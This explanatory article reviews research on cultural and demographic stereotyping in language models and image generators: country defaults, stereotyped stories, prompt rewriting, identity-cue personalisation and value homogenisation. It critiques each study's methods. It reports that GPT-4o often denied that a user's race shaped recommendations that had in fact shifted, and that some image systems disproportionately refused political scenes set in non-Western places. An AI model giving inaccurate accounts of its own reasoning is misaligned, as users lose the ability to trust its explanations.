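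Both findings can be true, because one concerns differences within a group and the other concerns differences between groups. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by 0.6 points in their average answer to a question, and the variance within each is 1.8. Each average lies 0.3 from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is 0.3² = 0.09. Group membership then explains 0.09/(0.09 + 1.8), or about 5% of the variation. Now suppose a model gets both averages right but shrinks the variance within each group to 0.09. Group membership then explains 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or 50% of the variation.

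A model can make politics look ten times as decisive as it is by making people on each side agree with each other more than real people do, without exaggerating the gap between left and right. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which simulated people varied less than real ones on 154 of 164 outcomes, so this reduced variation probably accounts for some of the apparent stereotyping.

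Models can also exaggerate the differences between countries, and whether they do depends heavily on the prompt. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, had four open models answer survey questions as residents of different countries. They measured how far each country's answers were from the average across countries, and compared this with the same measure for real respondents. When the prompt gave only a country, the simulated differences were 184% to 501% of the size of the real ones. When it gave a detailed profile with personality, beliefs and lifestyle, they were 14% to 59%.

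The detailed profiles drew those attributes from a fixed list that took no account of the country, so some of that flattening came from the researchers' set-up. Even so, the models produced caricatures when given only a nationality, but described countries in nearly interchangeable ways when given many personal details unrelated to nationality.

### Which country comes to mind

A model also has to choose an example when the user hasn't named a group. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions, such as what values shape family life, and told models to choose the place themselves. They translated the questions into 24 languages and put them to eight models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Command R, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Magistral Small and Qwen3-Next. They then used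 GPT-4o mini to identify the places in each answer, which it did with 98% accuracy on a sample of 264.

In about two thirds of the 253,440 answers, the models chose a country where the language of the question is official. The share ranged from 43% for Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. A question in Greek, for example, mostly gets an answer about Greece or Cyprus. This is good evidence against the idea that every model presents one Western culture to everybody.

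Japan stands out among the remaining countries, with 13,261 mentions, compared with 9,518 for the United States and 3,940 for India. The preference for Japan was strongest in English, where 27% of answers mentioned Japan and 31% mentioned any country with English as an official language.

The title overstates the case, though. Japan appears in about 5% of all the answers. It was the most-mentioned foreign country in five models, tied with the United States in Gemini, and came second in GPT-4o mini and Command R. The counting method also favors Japan, because mentions of the United States in English don't count as foreign. In the 22 languages where both countries count as foreign, each leads in 11, and Japan's overall lead shrinks to 10,368 mentions against 8,782.

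The language of the question also affected how many countries or regions the models named. Each model named an average of 157 in English and 49 in Hausa. Across the 24 languages, models tended to name more places in languages with more text online (a rank correlation of 0.84). Questions in Assamese got a local example 83% of the time, which may be what the user wants. But the study recorded only which country a model chose, so it can't show whether the answers about Assam were good.

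Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared 12 post-trained models with their original versions to find where the concentration began, using only English questions. They measured normalised entropy, which is 1 when every country gets an equal share of the mentions and 0 when one country gets them all. Entropy was lower after post-training in 11 of the 12 comparisons. It fell from 0.81 to 0.63 in Mistral 7B and rose only in Gemma 2 9B, from 0.70 to 0.71.

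Ten of the 12 post-trained models named more countries than before post-training. Mistral 7B, for example, went from 91 to 160. Post-training seems to have widened the range of countries models named while concentrating more of their answers on a few. In the OLMo models, where the researchers could test an intermediate version, most of this concentration had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning. In OLMo 2 7B, entropy fell from 0.84 to 0.63 during that stage and then stayed almost level.

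A model's origin can matter as well as the language of the prompt. Kan, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* that Western models prioritise values such as autonomy, while Chinese models favour values such as harmony. This is another reason to doubt that there is a single global default, though a model that favours harmony for every user represents individuals no better than one that always favours autonomy.

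National labels can hide what countries share. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions*, an article from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, describes a survey in which 80 people from 16 world regions ranked nine subjects by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. They put a national dish and currency near the country-specific end, but convenience foods near the common end. All eight models in the comparison placed food beside currency, treating it as specific to each country.

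### Cities and characters

In the travel recommendations that Qadri and colleagues collected from PaLM 2, some regions appeared only for certain interests. Southern Asia appeared mainly when the user wanted a spiritual journey, and Varanasi made up 68% of its mentions. Eastern Europe appeared for architecture and African cities for "authentic places", while Western and Southern European cities appeared for most interests. How often a region appeared was a poor guide to how varied its cities were. Paris made up 94% of the mentions of Western Europe, while Northern Africa appeared in only eight responses but with five different cities.

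The same researchers also examined how a model describes places that the user names. They gave PaLM, the predecessor of PaLM 2, five prompts about each of 50 cities and collected 2,500 descriptions. In December 2022, annotators in India marked the themes in each. Eight of the ten cities with the most cultural descriptions were Western, and nine of the ten with the fewest were in Africa or Asia. Seven of the ten cities with the most economic descriptions were in Africa or Asia.

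Qadri and colleagues see in this an old pattern of associating Europe with culture and Africa with development problems. However, the contrast is between continents, and descriptions of African cities mentioned culture slightly more often than the economy (21.4% against 20.0%). The study also has no standard for how often each theme should appear, and Lagos really is a commercial centre. The better evidence is that earlier media research found news coverage of Africa relied on the same economic vocabulary. A model trained on that coverage could easily have learned to use it.

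Stories let a model add more details that nobody requested. In *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) searched 500,000 very short stories for characters with a nationality other than American. The stories came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Claude 2.0 and PaLM 2. Half of the prompts involved no power difference, such as one about an American doctor working overtime. The other half paired a powerful character with a less powerful one, such as an American doctor and a patient in need.

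Foreign countries came up in 11,830 of the stories without a power difference, but only 210 of those had a foreign character. The rest mentioned things like a cuisine, a language or a holiday. In the stories with a power difference, 8,919 of the less powerful characters were foreign, compared with 145 of the powerful ones, a ratio of 61.5 to 1.

The ratio is weaker evidence than it looks because the prompts specified that the powerful character was American. A story about "an American doctor" is unlikely to include a Nigerian doctor, but the patient could come from anywhere. To address this, Nguyen and colleagues ran a second test with GPT-4.1 Nano, in which the powerful character came from each of 195 countries in turn. Only 172 of the 292,500 stories included a character of another nationality. Prompts about the United States produced 21 of these, more than prompts about any other country.

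The researchers conclude that models subordinate foreigners mainly in American settings, and that the change of model had little to do with the drop. They note that 1.4% of the new American stories had a less powerful foreign character, close to the 1.8% in the old ones. But the 1.8% is a share of all 500,000 stories, including the half without a less powerful character. Among the comparable 250,000, the share is about 3.6%. The newer model may therefore have been less prone to the pattern, and the test can't separate that from the effect of the change in wording.

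The roles given to each nationality are more informative, since the prompts didn't dictate them. Characters from India, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine appeared 59% of the time as a new employee mentored by an American software developer. Characters from a group of eight countries that includes Guatemala, Haiti, Kenya and Nigeria appeared 58% of the time as the patient of an American doctor. Characters from a group of 14 mostly richer countries, including France, Japan and Brazil, had much more varied roles, and the most common, a friend who learns a new skill, made up only 20% of their appearances. In one story by Claude 2.0, Juan has just moved from Mexico and is struggling in Spanish class until an American student helps him.

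Some differences remained in the second test, where people from every country were the main characters and the prompts differed only in the country. Phrases like "mango tree" and "bustling market" were more common in stories about the 135 members of the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries at the United Nations, while phrases like "final exam" and "star student" were more common in stories about the other, richer countries.

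### Pictures and the rewritten prompt

When someone asks a commercial image generator for "a living room in Finland", a language model may rewrite the request before it reaches the image model. Users usually can't see this rewriting or turn it off. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, examined this step in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5, using data from January 2025 for DALL-E 3 and from March and April 2026 for the others.

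The study used 280 English descriptions of everyday scenes that named no country, plus versions of each for 31 pairings of a language and a place, such as Italian and Italy, for a total of 8,960 prompts. It first measured how much naming a place changed the meaning of the rewritten prompt compared with the version that named none. Naming the United States changed it least in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31, where 0 means no change), so a request that named no country already came out looking fairly American. Naming Finland, in Finnish, changed it most, by up to 0.47. A high score isn't a fault in itself, because a picture of Finland should differ from one with no specified place.

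The Cultural Flattening Score looks for a small stock of words that the system adds whatever the subject. The calculation has four steps:

1. List the content words that appear in the rewritten prompt but not in the original, leaving out place names.
2. Give each word a score that is high if the system often adds it for this place and rarely for others.
3. Calculate prevalence, the share of the different added words whose scores are above a threshold (the 75th percentile for that system), and spread, the share of prompts that received at least one of the ten highest-scoring words.
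4. Take the average: Cultural Flattening Score = (prevalence + spread) / 2.

A place with a prevalence of 18% and a spread of 92% scores 0.55, which is what Finland got from GPT-Image for prompts in Swedish. This was one of the highest scores in the study. Switzerland also scored near the top in all three of its languages, so being wealthy and European evidently did not prevent high scores. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages.

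Urman and colleagues say that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening, but their formula is a simple average, which lets one make up for the other. A place with 50% on both would score 0.50, below Finland's 0.55. A geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two numbers, would reverse the order. The place with 50% on both would still score 0.50, but one with 18% and 92%, which average 0.55, would score 0.41. The Swiss and Nordic places hold their position because of spread alone, so the ranking depends on the choice of formula, and the researchers could reasonably have chosen a different one.

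The added words for Finland included snow, pine and birch, even in scenes about advertising or politics. For Switzerland they included chalets and fondue, for Egypt pyramids and hieroglyphs, and for Mexico sombreros, mariachi and cactus. DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image also refused some requests, disproportionately those for political scenes in non-Western or authoritarian places.

To check whether the image model might have drawn all this without rewritten prompts, Urman and colleagues gave the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewrites to two open image models that don't rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. A third model described the pictures, and the researchers calculated flattening scores from its descriptions. The rewritten prompts raised the average score from 0.75 to 0.86 with SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 with Flux.

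Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia only after the prompts were rewritten, as did pubs and cobblestones for the United Kingdom. For India, the image models added bindis and dhotis even when given the original prompts, and rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. The main test covered only four English-speaking settings, with a smaller check on Switzerland, but within those it shows that rewriting causes part of the stereotyping, which retraining the image model alone wouldn't remove.

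Word counts can't determine what a good picture of Finland would contain, and Urman and colleagues leave that question to the communities concerned. In *I Don't See Myself Represented Here at All*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2025) studied how users of different genders and nationalities experienced harmful portrayals in pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The title describes a lack of representation, which a score based on added words can't detect. An image generator could leave out the snow and the birch trees and still never show anyone a Finnish viewer would take for a neighbour. Finnish viewers may also disagree about whether the snow belongs in the picture.

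## How signs of a user's identity change what a chatbot recommends

A chatbot can draw on its associations with a group even if the user never names that group. An identity cue as small as a hobby can change its answer to an unrelated request. Researchers call this implicit personalisation when the user hasn't stated the identity.

### From cue to list

Suppose two people ask for five films in exactly the same words, but one of them mentioned a Kwanzaa celebration earlier in the chat.

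1. The mention becomes part of the prompt, along with the request.
2. The model converts the whole prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations. The mention changes those numbers in ways that reflect what usually appears near the word "Kwanzaa" in the training text, including Black Americans and films about them.
3. The changed activations make some titles more probable and others less so, and a different list comes out.

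Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested how hints of a user's identity affect film recommendations in five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They generated pairs of chats that ended in the same request for five films. One chat in each pair contained hints of a race, gender or age group, and the other had neutral filler. They then compared how much the hints changed the model's activations with how much they changed the list of films. The correlation was highest, at 0.87, for hints of an Asian user in Llama 3 8B. Hints of a Black user or a child shifted the recommendations of all five models, while hints of a White user shifted none.

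Yan and colleagues tested for cause by removing the part of the activations linked to race while the model was writing its answer. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the share of films associated with the hinted race by up to 12.8 percentage points, while removing a random part had almost no effect. So the race-linked activations cause some of the shift in recommendations. But Kwanzaa is a topic as well as an identity cue, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the user seeming to be Black from the effect of the chat being about Kwanzaa.

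Cues can also come from outside the current chat. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT accounts a set of opinions on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, using either memory or custom instructions. They then opened new chats and asked eight questions on other subjects. Accounts with typically Republican opinions got more answers that mentioned "economy" and "local", while those with typically Democratic opinions got more that mentioned "democracy" and "global". This was a small qualitative study of GPT-4o, so it shows that opinions can carry over but not how often they do.

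### Universities and neighbourhoods

*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) tested requests with higher stakes than film recommendations. In one set, a high-school student in the United States gave their grades and test scores and asked for five universities. In the other, a new graduate with a monthly budget asked for five neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago.

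The requests covered four racial groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) and three levels of disclosure:

- **None.** The user writes standard American English and gives only generic details, such as "I play sports".
- **Implicit.** The user writes with some features of a dialect, or mentions a sport, club, job or hobby that people associate with the group.
- **Explicit.** The user adds "Keep in mind that I am Black", or the equivalent for another group.

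The published results come from about 120,000 requests made in February 2025 to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have replaced all seven.

The main measure uses official statistics on who studies or lives in each recommended place. For a list of recommendations R and a racial group g:

Mean share(R, g) = (1 / |R|) × Σ (people of group g in r / all people in r)

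The sum runs over every place r in the list, and |R| is the number of places. If four universities have 7% Black students and a fifth has 82%, the mean share is (4 × 7 + 82)/5 = 22%. Swapping in one historically Black university can therefore triple a list's score. A very different list, of five universities with 22% each, would get the same score.

These are the mean shares, in per cent, for GPT-4o's neighbourhood recommendations:

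| User's race | No cue | Dialect | Associated job, hobby or amenity | Stated race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 10.6 | 10.4 | 14.3 | 15.2 |
| Black | 12.5 | 12.5 | 19.7 | 34.1 |
| Hispanic | 35.2 | 35.7 | 41.6 | 47.1 |
| White | 39.2 | 38.1 | 41.0 | 39.2 |

Dialect had little effect here or in the other models. Associated details had a clearer effect, and stating a race usually had the largest. For universities, GPT-4o's mean share for Black users rose from 9.4% with no cue to 14.0% with an associated detail and 27.6% with a stated race. GPT-4o mini's share barely changed with associated details, going from 11.2% to 11.0%.

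The design probably makes the effect of hints look larger than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers asked each model which things were "most uniquely and stereotypically associated" with each group and chose the hints from its answers, so each model received hints that it already linked with the group. The neighbourhood requests also included an amenity that the user wanted to live near, which is a good reason to recommend a different area. The university requests don't have this second problem.

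When users stated their race, the recommendations were also narrow. Kantharuban and colleagues measured this with normalised entropy, where a higher score means a more even spread across neighbourhoods. The real distribution of each group's residents scored between 0.77 and 0.87, while the models' recommendations scored between 0.11 and 0.62. Llama 3.1 70B's recommendations to Black users scored lowest. The neighbourhoods it named contained only 7.8% of the Black residents of the three cities, compared with over half for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The 7.8% figure means that Llama responded to users who said they were Black by recommending the same few places. White users got narrow lists too, and advice for a newcomer on a budget ought to be narrower than the full distribution of residents.

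The models' explanations also differed. Users of every group gave the same range of transport needs, but when only the dialect varied, the explanations emphasised subways and buses for Black users, bike lanes for Hispanic users and access by car for Asian users. When race was stated, the explanations mentioned science and engineering programmes more often for Asian users and agricultural programmes more often for Black users. The mentions of agricultural programmes may reflect the names of several historically Black universities, such as North Carolina A&T, which include the word "Agricultural".

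### No cue is not neutral

Leaving out identity cues does not make a model's recommendations neutral. Kantharuban and colleagues find that its default recommendations resemble those it gives White users. In the table, adding "Keep in mind that I am White" left the mean share at 39.2%. They conclude that White users get much the same list whether or not they mention race, while everyone else has to disclose more to get a list adapted to them.

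The default university lists were already about 78% White, so their White share had little room to rise. The neighbourhood lists had plenty of room, so this doesn't explain their results. Among the exceptions was Llama 3.1 405B. When users mentioned details associated with White people, the White share of the neighbourhoods it recommended rose from 51.5% to 62.5%.

A larger problem is that mean share measures who lives in a place, not whether the place suits the user. A Black student may want a historically Black university, or the best marine biology course she can afford. The results show whose demographics the default resembles, but they show that the default serves White users better only if we assume that people prefer places with more of their own group.

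### Asking whether race mattered

After each list, the researchers asked, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" The models usually said yes when a non-White user had stated their race, but much less often for Asian users asking about universities. When race was only implied, they said yes at most 7.7% of the time. They almost never said yes to White users.

When GPT-4o answered no to Black users, the neighbourhoods it recommended were 15.9% Black on average, compared with 35.6% when it answered yes and 12.5% when there was no identity cue. Its denials were therefore unreliable, though some may have been true, because some of those lists may have been the same without the cue.

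A user can't find out which by asking, because the model answers from the text of the conversation. It doesn't generate the list it would have given someone else and compare the two.

### What a first name adds

Names are a common cue because chatbots often store them. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) took 30 popular first names from each of 30 countries and put "My name is" and the name before questions about food, clothing and traditions. A language model judged whether each answer leaned towards the culture the name came from, and matched human judgements 91% of the time. To measure the effect of the name, the researchers subtracted the percentage of answers that leaned towards that culture when the same questions were asked without a name. For example, if 12% of answers lean towards Japan with a Japanese name and 2% do without a name, the effect is 10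 percentage points.

On average, including a user's name raised the share of culturally specific answers from 0.1% to 5% for clothing and from 6.1% to 9.8% for traditions. Most answers still showed no detectable adaptation. The effects varied widely between countries. Names from Japan, Korea and India had some of the strongest effects, at 20 to 35 percentage points, while names from Switzerland, Canada and Sweden sometimes made suggestions from those countries less common than with no name.

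This is partly because many names are used in several countries. For "James", 12.2% of answers leaned towards the United States, 5.5% towards the United Kingdom and 0.6% towards Canada. For "Maria", 11.5% leaned towards Mexico and 0.8% towards Portugal.

Pawar and colleagues also asked models to list the possible countries for a name and then to choose one. For 92.5% of the Canadian names, the models listed Canada but chose another country. Forcing a choice makes this result, which the researchers call flattening, almost unavoidable. Far more people are called James in the United States than in Canada, so the United States is the better guess for that name, even though it is wrong for every Canadian James. The recommendations are better evidence, because nothing forced the models to assume a country before suggesting a meal.

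### From scripted hobbies to real conversations

A chatbot can infer things about a user without stating them. For *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) wrote 14,000 scripted conversations and ran them through three small open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In each conversation, a user talked for six rounds about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, some of them stereotypical of a group. The researchers then used a probe, a simple classifier they had trained to predict a user's group from the model's activations.

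When users didn't mention their race but talked about things like miso soup, the probe classified the user as Asian from Gemma's activations in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. But when users asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers. The assumption appeared in less direct ways, such as when Llama was asked for a story about the user at a festival from "my culture" and wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

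Even when users stated their gender, the probe read the wrong one from Llama up to 38.6% of the time if they then talked about hobbies stereotypical of another gender, such as a man discussing clothing design. The wrong gender also appeared more often in Gemma's answers.

The probe results need some caution. The researchers inserted the words "I think the race of this user is" before each reading, so they measured what the model guessed when prompted, and that guess may not have affected an ordinary reply. The probe also tended to classify users of Gemma and Llama as children when there were no stereotypical topics.

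Results are rather different in real conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used about 34,500 chats by people who had reported attributes such as their age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers added questions about salaries, benefits, medical care, law and politics to the end of each chat, and had Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B answer them.

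The differences between groups were small. Where they were statistically significant, recommended salaries differed by an average of $360 a year between the two groups furthest apart, and never by more than $571. On the yes-or-no questions, at most 2.5 answers out of 50 differed. Individual chats, by contrast, could change a recommended salary by as much as $20,000.

The subject of the earlier chat predicted the advice better than the user's group did. A chat about luxury travel led to higher salary recommendations, and one about budgets or job hunting led to lower ones. The table shows the average difference between the salaries that Gemma recommended to two users:

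| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds roughly $180 to the difference, while changing the group adds between $3 and $14. Most of the difference is present even when both match, so the broad topic labels also leave much of it unexplained.

The models also had trouble inferring users' attributes. The researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to infer seven of them from a chat. Gender and English proficiency were the only two on which it did better than always guessing the most common answer.

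This makes it seem less likely that models usually infer a user's group from cues and then base their answer on that group. Younger people in the data talked more about job searches, and chats about job searches led to lower salary recommendations, so young people could get lower figures without the model inferring anyone's age. Topic explains only part of the effect, since including it in the analysis reduced the influence of group attributes by only about 14%. But the role of topic still affects which remedies might work. When Neplenbroek and colleagues told the models not to base advice on any user characteristics, the instruction helped only with the political questions.

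These small differences are compatible with the large ones for universities and neighbourhoods, which came from a stated race or from hints chosen for their stereotypical associations. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) likewise finds that highly explicit cues have stronger effects than implicit ones. The conclusion can depend on the type of cue, as the title of *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) indicates.

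### Adding one sentence

To separate an identity cue from a topic, one can keep the user's history fixed and add a single fact. Gan and Dong (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, did this with a framework called PromptShift. They sampled up to 600 users each from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, and from Last.fm. A model saw 25 films or tracks that a user had liked and recommended new ones, with three kinds of prompt:

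- a history-only prompt, which asked for recommendations based on the 25 items;
- the same prompt with one added sentence, such as "The user's profile: gender is female.";
- three paraphrases of the history-only instruction, with no identity information.

Language models often change their answers when someone rewords a question, so without the paraphrases, any difference between the first two lists could look like an effect of gender.

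Gan and Dong call the amount of change Drift. It compares the top 20 items in two lists and gives more weight to the highest places:

Drift = 1 − [ ((1 − p)/p) × Σ (X_d / d) × p^d + (X_20 / 20) × p^20 ], with p = 0.9

Here X_d is the number of items that appear in the top d places of both lists, and the sum runs from d = 1 to 20. Identical lists score 0, and lists with nothing in common score 1. Replacing the last item with a new one gives a Drift of 0.007, while replacing the first gives 0.26. Swapping the first two items gives 0.10.

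The second measure, SliceShift, measures whether the list moved towards items popular with the group in the added sentence. A "slice" is everyone in the data with the same recorded attribute, such as all the women. An item's popularity in a slice is the number of people in the slice who liked it, divided by the number who liked the slice's most-liked item. Its excess popularity is its popularity in the slice minus its popularity among all users. A film that scores 0.55 among women and 0.45 among all users has an excess of +0.10. SliceShift is the average excess in the list with the added sentence minus the average excess in the history-only list.

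In a list of 20, replacing one item at −0.10 with one at +0.10 raises the average by 0.20/20 = 0.01, so a SliceShift of 0.06 is equivalent to six such swaps.

The results below average over three kinds of added sentence, giving the user's gender, age or both:

| Data and model | Drift from paraphrasing | Extra Drift with identity | SliceShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.495 | 0.076 | 0.060 |
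| MovieLens, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.464 | 0.062 | 0.055 |
| MovieLens, Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.070 | 0.058 |
| Last.fm, GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.611 | 0.027 | 0.068 |
| Last.fm, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.583 | 0.033 | 0.061 |
| Last.fm, Qwen3-8B | 0.576 | 0.049 | 0.065 |

Rewording the instruction alone produced a Drift of 0.45 to 0.61. The identity sentence added only 0.03 to 0.08, less than the effect of swapping the top two items. Someone who compared a list with and without "gender is female" would see many changes, but most would not be evidence of a gender effect.

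The direction of the change is more worrying than the amount. SliceShift was positive in all six cases, and the equivalent of six swaps in a list of 20 is enough for a user to notice. However, Gan and Dong use the paraphrases as a control only for Drift and don't report how much SliceShift rewording alone would produce. They also give no confidence intervals for these averages.

The popularity scores have a subtler problem, because each slice's scores are relative to its own favourite. Suppose 20% of women and 20% of all users like a film. If the women's favourite film appeals to 40% of them, the film scores 0.50 among women. If the overall favourite appeals to 60% of users, the same film scores 0.33 overall. Its excess is therefore +0.17, although women like it no more than anyone else. In such a slice, a move towards generally popular films could be mistaken for a move towards women's tastes.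 However, SliceShift rose slightly when the researchers penalised items that were popular among all users, which counts against this explanation.

The study shows that a sentence about the user's gender or age shifts recommendations towards those associated with a group. It doesn't show whether users liked those recommendations less, because it doesn't compare their accuracy with that of lists based only on the user's history.

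### Correcting the list afterwards

PromptShift also includes a reranker, which rearranges the list after the model has written it. The model supplies 30 candidates, the first five stay where they are, and each of the others gets a score:

Score = α × r + (1 − α) × (1 − popularity in the user's slice)

The value r depends on the model's original ranking and falls to 0.2 for the last candidate. The weight α is usually around 0.7 and always between 0.5 and 0.9. It is higher for users whose history is full of items popular in their slice, so the reranker changes their lists less.

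For example, suppose one track is in 10th place with a popularity of 0.8 in the user's slice, and another is in 25th place with a popularity of 0.1. If α is 0.7, the first scores 0.38 and the second 0.43, so the second moves ahead. For a user with more mainstream tastes and an α of 0.9, the first scores 0.43 and the second 0.29, so the order doesn't change.

On average, the reranker cut SliceShift from 0.061 to 0.023. The share of lists with at least one item that the user went on to like rose from 84% to 88%. Average NDCG, a measure of ranking quality that gives more credit to relevant items near the top, fell slightly, from 0.496 to 0.487. But it fell in four of the six cases, and by about 0.05 for GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen3-8B on Last.fm.

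At least one of the reported gains is larger than the described procedure allows. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the position of each user's first relevant item. For Qwen3-8B on Last.fm, it rose from 0.425 to 0.536, a gain of 0.111, and 89% of the final lists contained a relevant item. To average 0.536, at least 47% of lists must have a relevant item in the first five places. The reranker doesn't change those places, so it can't change the MRR of those lists. At most 43% of lists can have their first relevant item further down, and each can contribute no more than 1/6, which limits the total gain in MRR to 0.071. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the reranker's effects on accuracy are uncertain, but the comparisons between prompts don't involve the reranker.

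A much simpler correction is to delete "gender is female" from the prompt. This restores the history-only list, where SliceShift is zero by definition. The reranker makes sense only if the profile has to stay in the prompt for some other reason, and it still uses the woman's recorded gender, to move her list away from what other women like.

### When identity belongs in the answer

Removing every identity cue would sometimes serve users badly. A child who asks for films should get a list suited to their age, and Yan and colleagues warn that suppressing age cues could remove that protection. Pawar and colleagues accept that someone called Takashi may welcome a sushi suggestion. A Black student who wants to hear about historically Black universities gets worse advice from a chatbot that ignores what she said about herself.

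Whether a chatbot should use a sign of the user's identity depends partly on how that information entered the conversation. A user who writes "Keep in mind that I am Black" is asking the chatbot to take race into account. A user who mentions a basketball team hasn't asked for that, and people of any race play basketball. A profile sentence that the operator inserted isn't a request from the user either. The distinction matters most for decisions such as housing, where Kantharuban and colleagues point to redlining, the practice of denying people from minority groups housing and services outside particular areas of American cities. A chatbot that infers a user's race and recommends areas to match without saying so would repeat part of that pattern and leave out places the user might have preferred.

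Another guide is whether the user would accept the identity-based reason for a recommendation if they heard it. A film's suitability for eight-year-olds is a reason to recommend it to an eight-year-old, but its popularity with women is a weak reason to recommend it to a woman when the prompt already lists her last 25 films.

An operator can check whether a cue influences the list by generating it with and without the cue, and by paraphrasing the request to see how much the list varies anyway. The operator could then show the user the result in a short note ("I included these two because you mentioned your age") with an option to turn the adjustment off. Kantharuban and colleagues and Neplenbroek and colleagues both argue that users should know when a system has inferred their identity and should control whether it uses the inference.

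Even users who state their identity may not say how it should affect the recommendations. A student who writes "Keep in mind that I am Black" may want a historically Black university or a mostly White one with a good record of supporting Black students, or she may be thinking of scholarships. Measured by mean share, only a higher proportion of Black students would make the recommendations a closer match. The chatbot could instead ask her what she meant.

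## Why accuracy about a group can mean error about its members

A system that gives every member of a group the average answer, like the one that rated everyone in a town 3 for liking spicy food, can be right about the group's average but wrong about most of its members.

Operators give a chatbot a demographic profile, a short list of attributes such as age and education, in the hope that it will suit the user better. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that profiles help models match people's values better on average by pulling the models' answers towards the middle of a demographic group. The evidence for this pull is good, but it is much harder to settle whether it amounts to stereotyping, because a careful guesser with no prejudice would also guess close to the middle of the group.

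### A thousand people and 55 questions

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about religion, work, trust, politics and other subjects. Zhong and colleagues took 1,000 respondents from its 2017–2022 wave and 55 questions, five from each of 11 subject areas. They put the questions, in English, to seven models under three conditions:

- **No information.** The model answers from its "general perspective". The researchers ran this 20 times and used the most common answer to each question for all 1,000 people.
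- **Profile.** The model sees the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status, with an instruction to tailor its answer to the user.
- **Dialogue.** The model sees a conversation of up to five turns about careers or investments, then answers the questions as if it were the user.

One of the 1,000 is a 57-year-old man with a clerical job in Serbia. In the profile condition, the model reads those facts as a list. In the dialogue condition, it reads a chat in which he mentions them while asking whether an advanced Excel certificate would raise his pay. GPT-5 wrote his side of the chat from his profile.

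### How the scores work

Value alignment accuracy compares the model's 55 answers for a person with the person's own:

Value alignment accuracy = (1/N) × Σ r(m, h)

Here m is the model's list of answers for one person, h is that person's own list, and the sum runs over all N people. The term r is Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when the two lists rise and fall exactly in step and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

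The homogenisation rate is the share of people for whom the model's answers lie closer to the group centroid than their own answers do:

Homogenisation rate = (number of people with ‖m − c‖ < ‖h − c‖) / N

The centroid c is the group's median answer to each question, and the double bars mean straight-line distance. The researchers calculate the rate separately for each of the six attributes and average the results. They therefore compare the Serbian clerk with the centroid for his age group, then with the one for clerical workers, and so on.

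A third score tracks the spread of answers inside a group:

Variance ratio = standard deviation of the model's answers in the group / standard deviation of people's answers in the group

A ratio below 1 means that the model makes the group's members more alike than they are.

Suppose a person answers two questions on a scale of 1 to 5 with (1, 5), the centroid is (3, 3), and the model predicts (2, 4). The prediction is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 from the centroid, and the person's answers are √(2² + 2²) = 2.83 from it. The homogenisation test counts this case as homogenised because the prediction is closer to the centroid than the person's answers are.

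But (2, 4) is a decent guess. It gets the direction of both answers right and is only 1.41 from the person's real answers, half as far as the centroid is. A model that predicted (5, 1), the opposite of the person's answers, would not count as homogenising, because the rate measures only distance from the centroid, and (5, 1) is 2.83 away from it.

Correlation has the opposite limitation. It captures which answers are high and which are low, but not how strongly the person holds them, so (2, 4) correlates perfectly with (1, 5). The same guess can therefore score well on accuracy and badly on homogenisation.

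### Higher accuracy, answers nearer the middle

| Model | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Homogenisation, profile | Homogenisation, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
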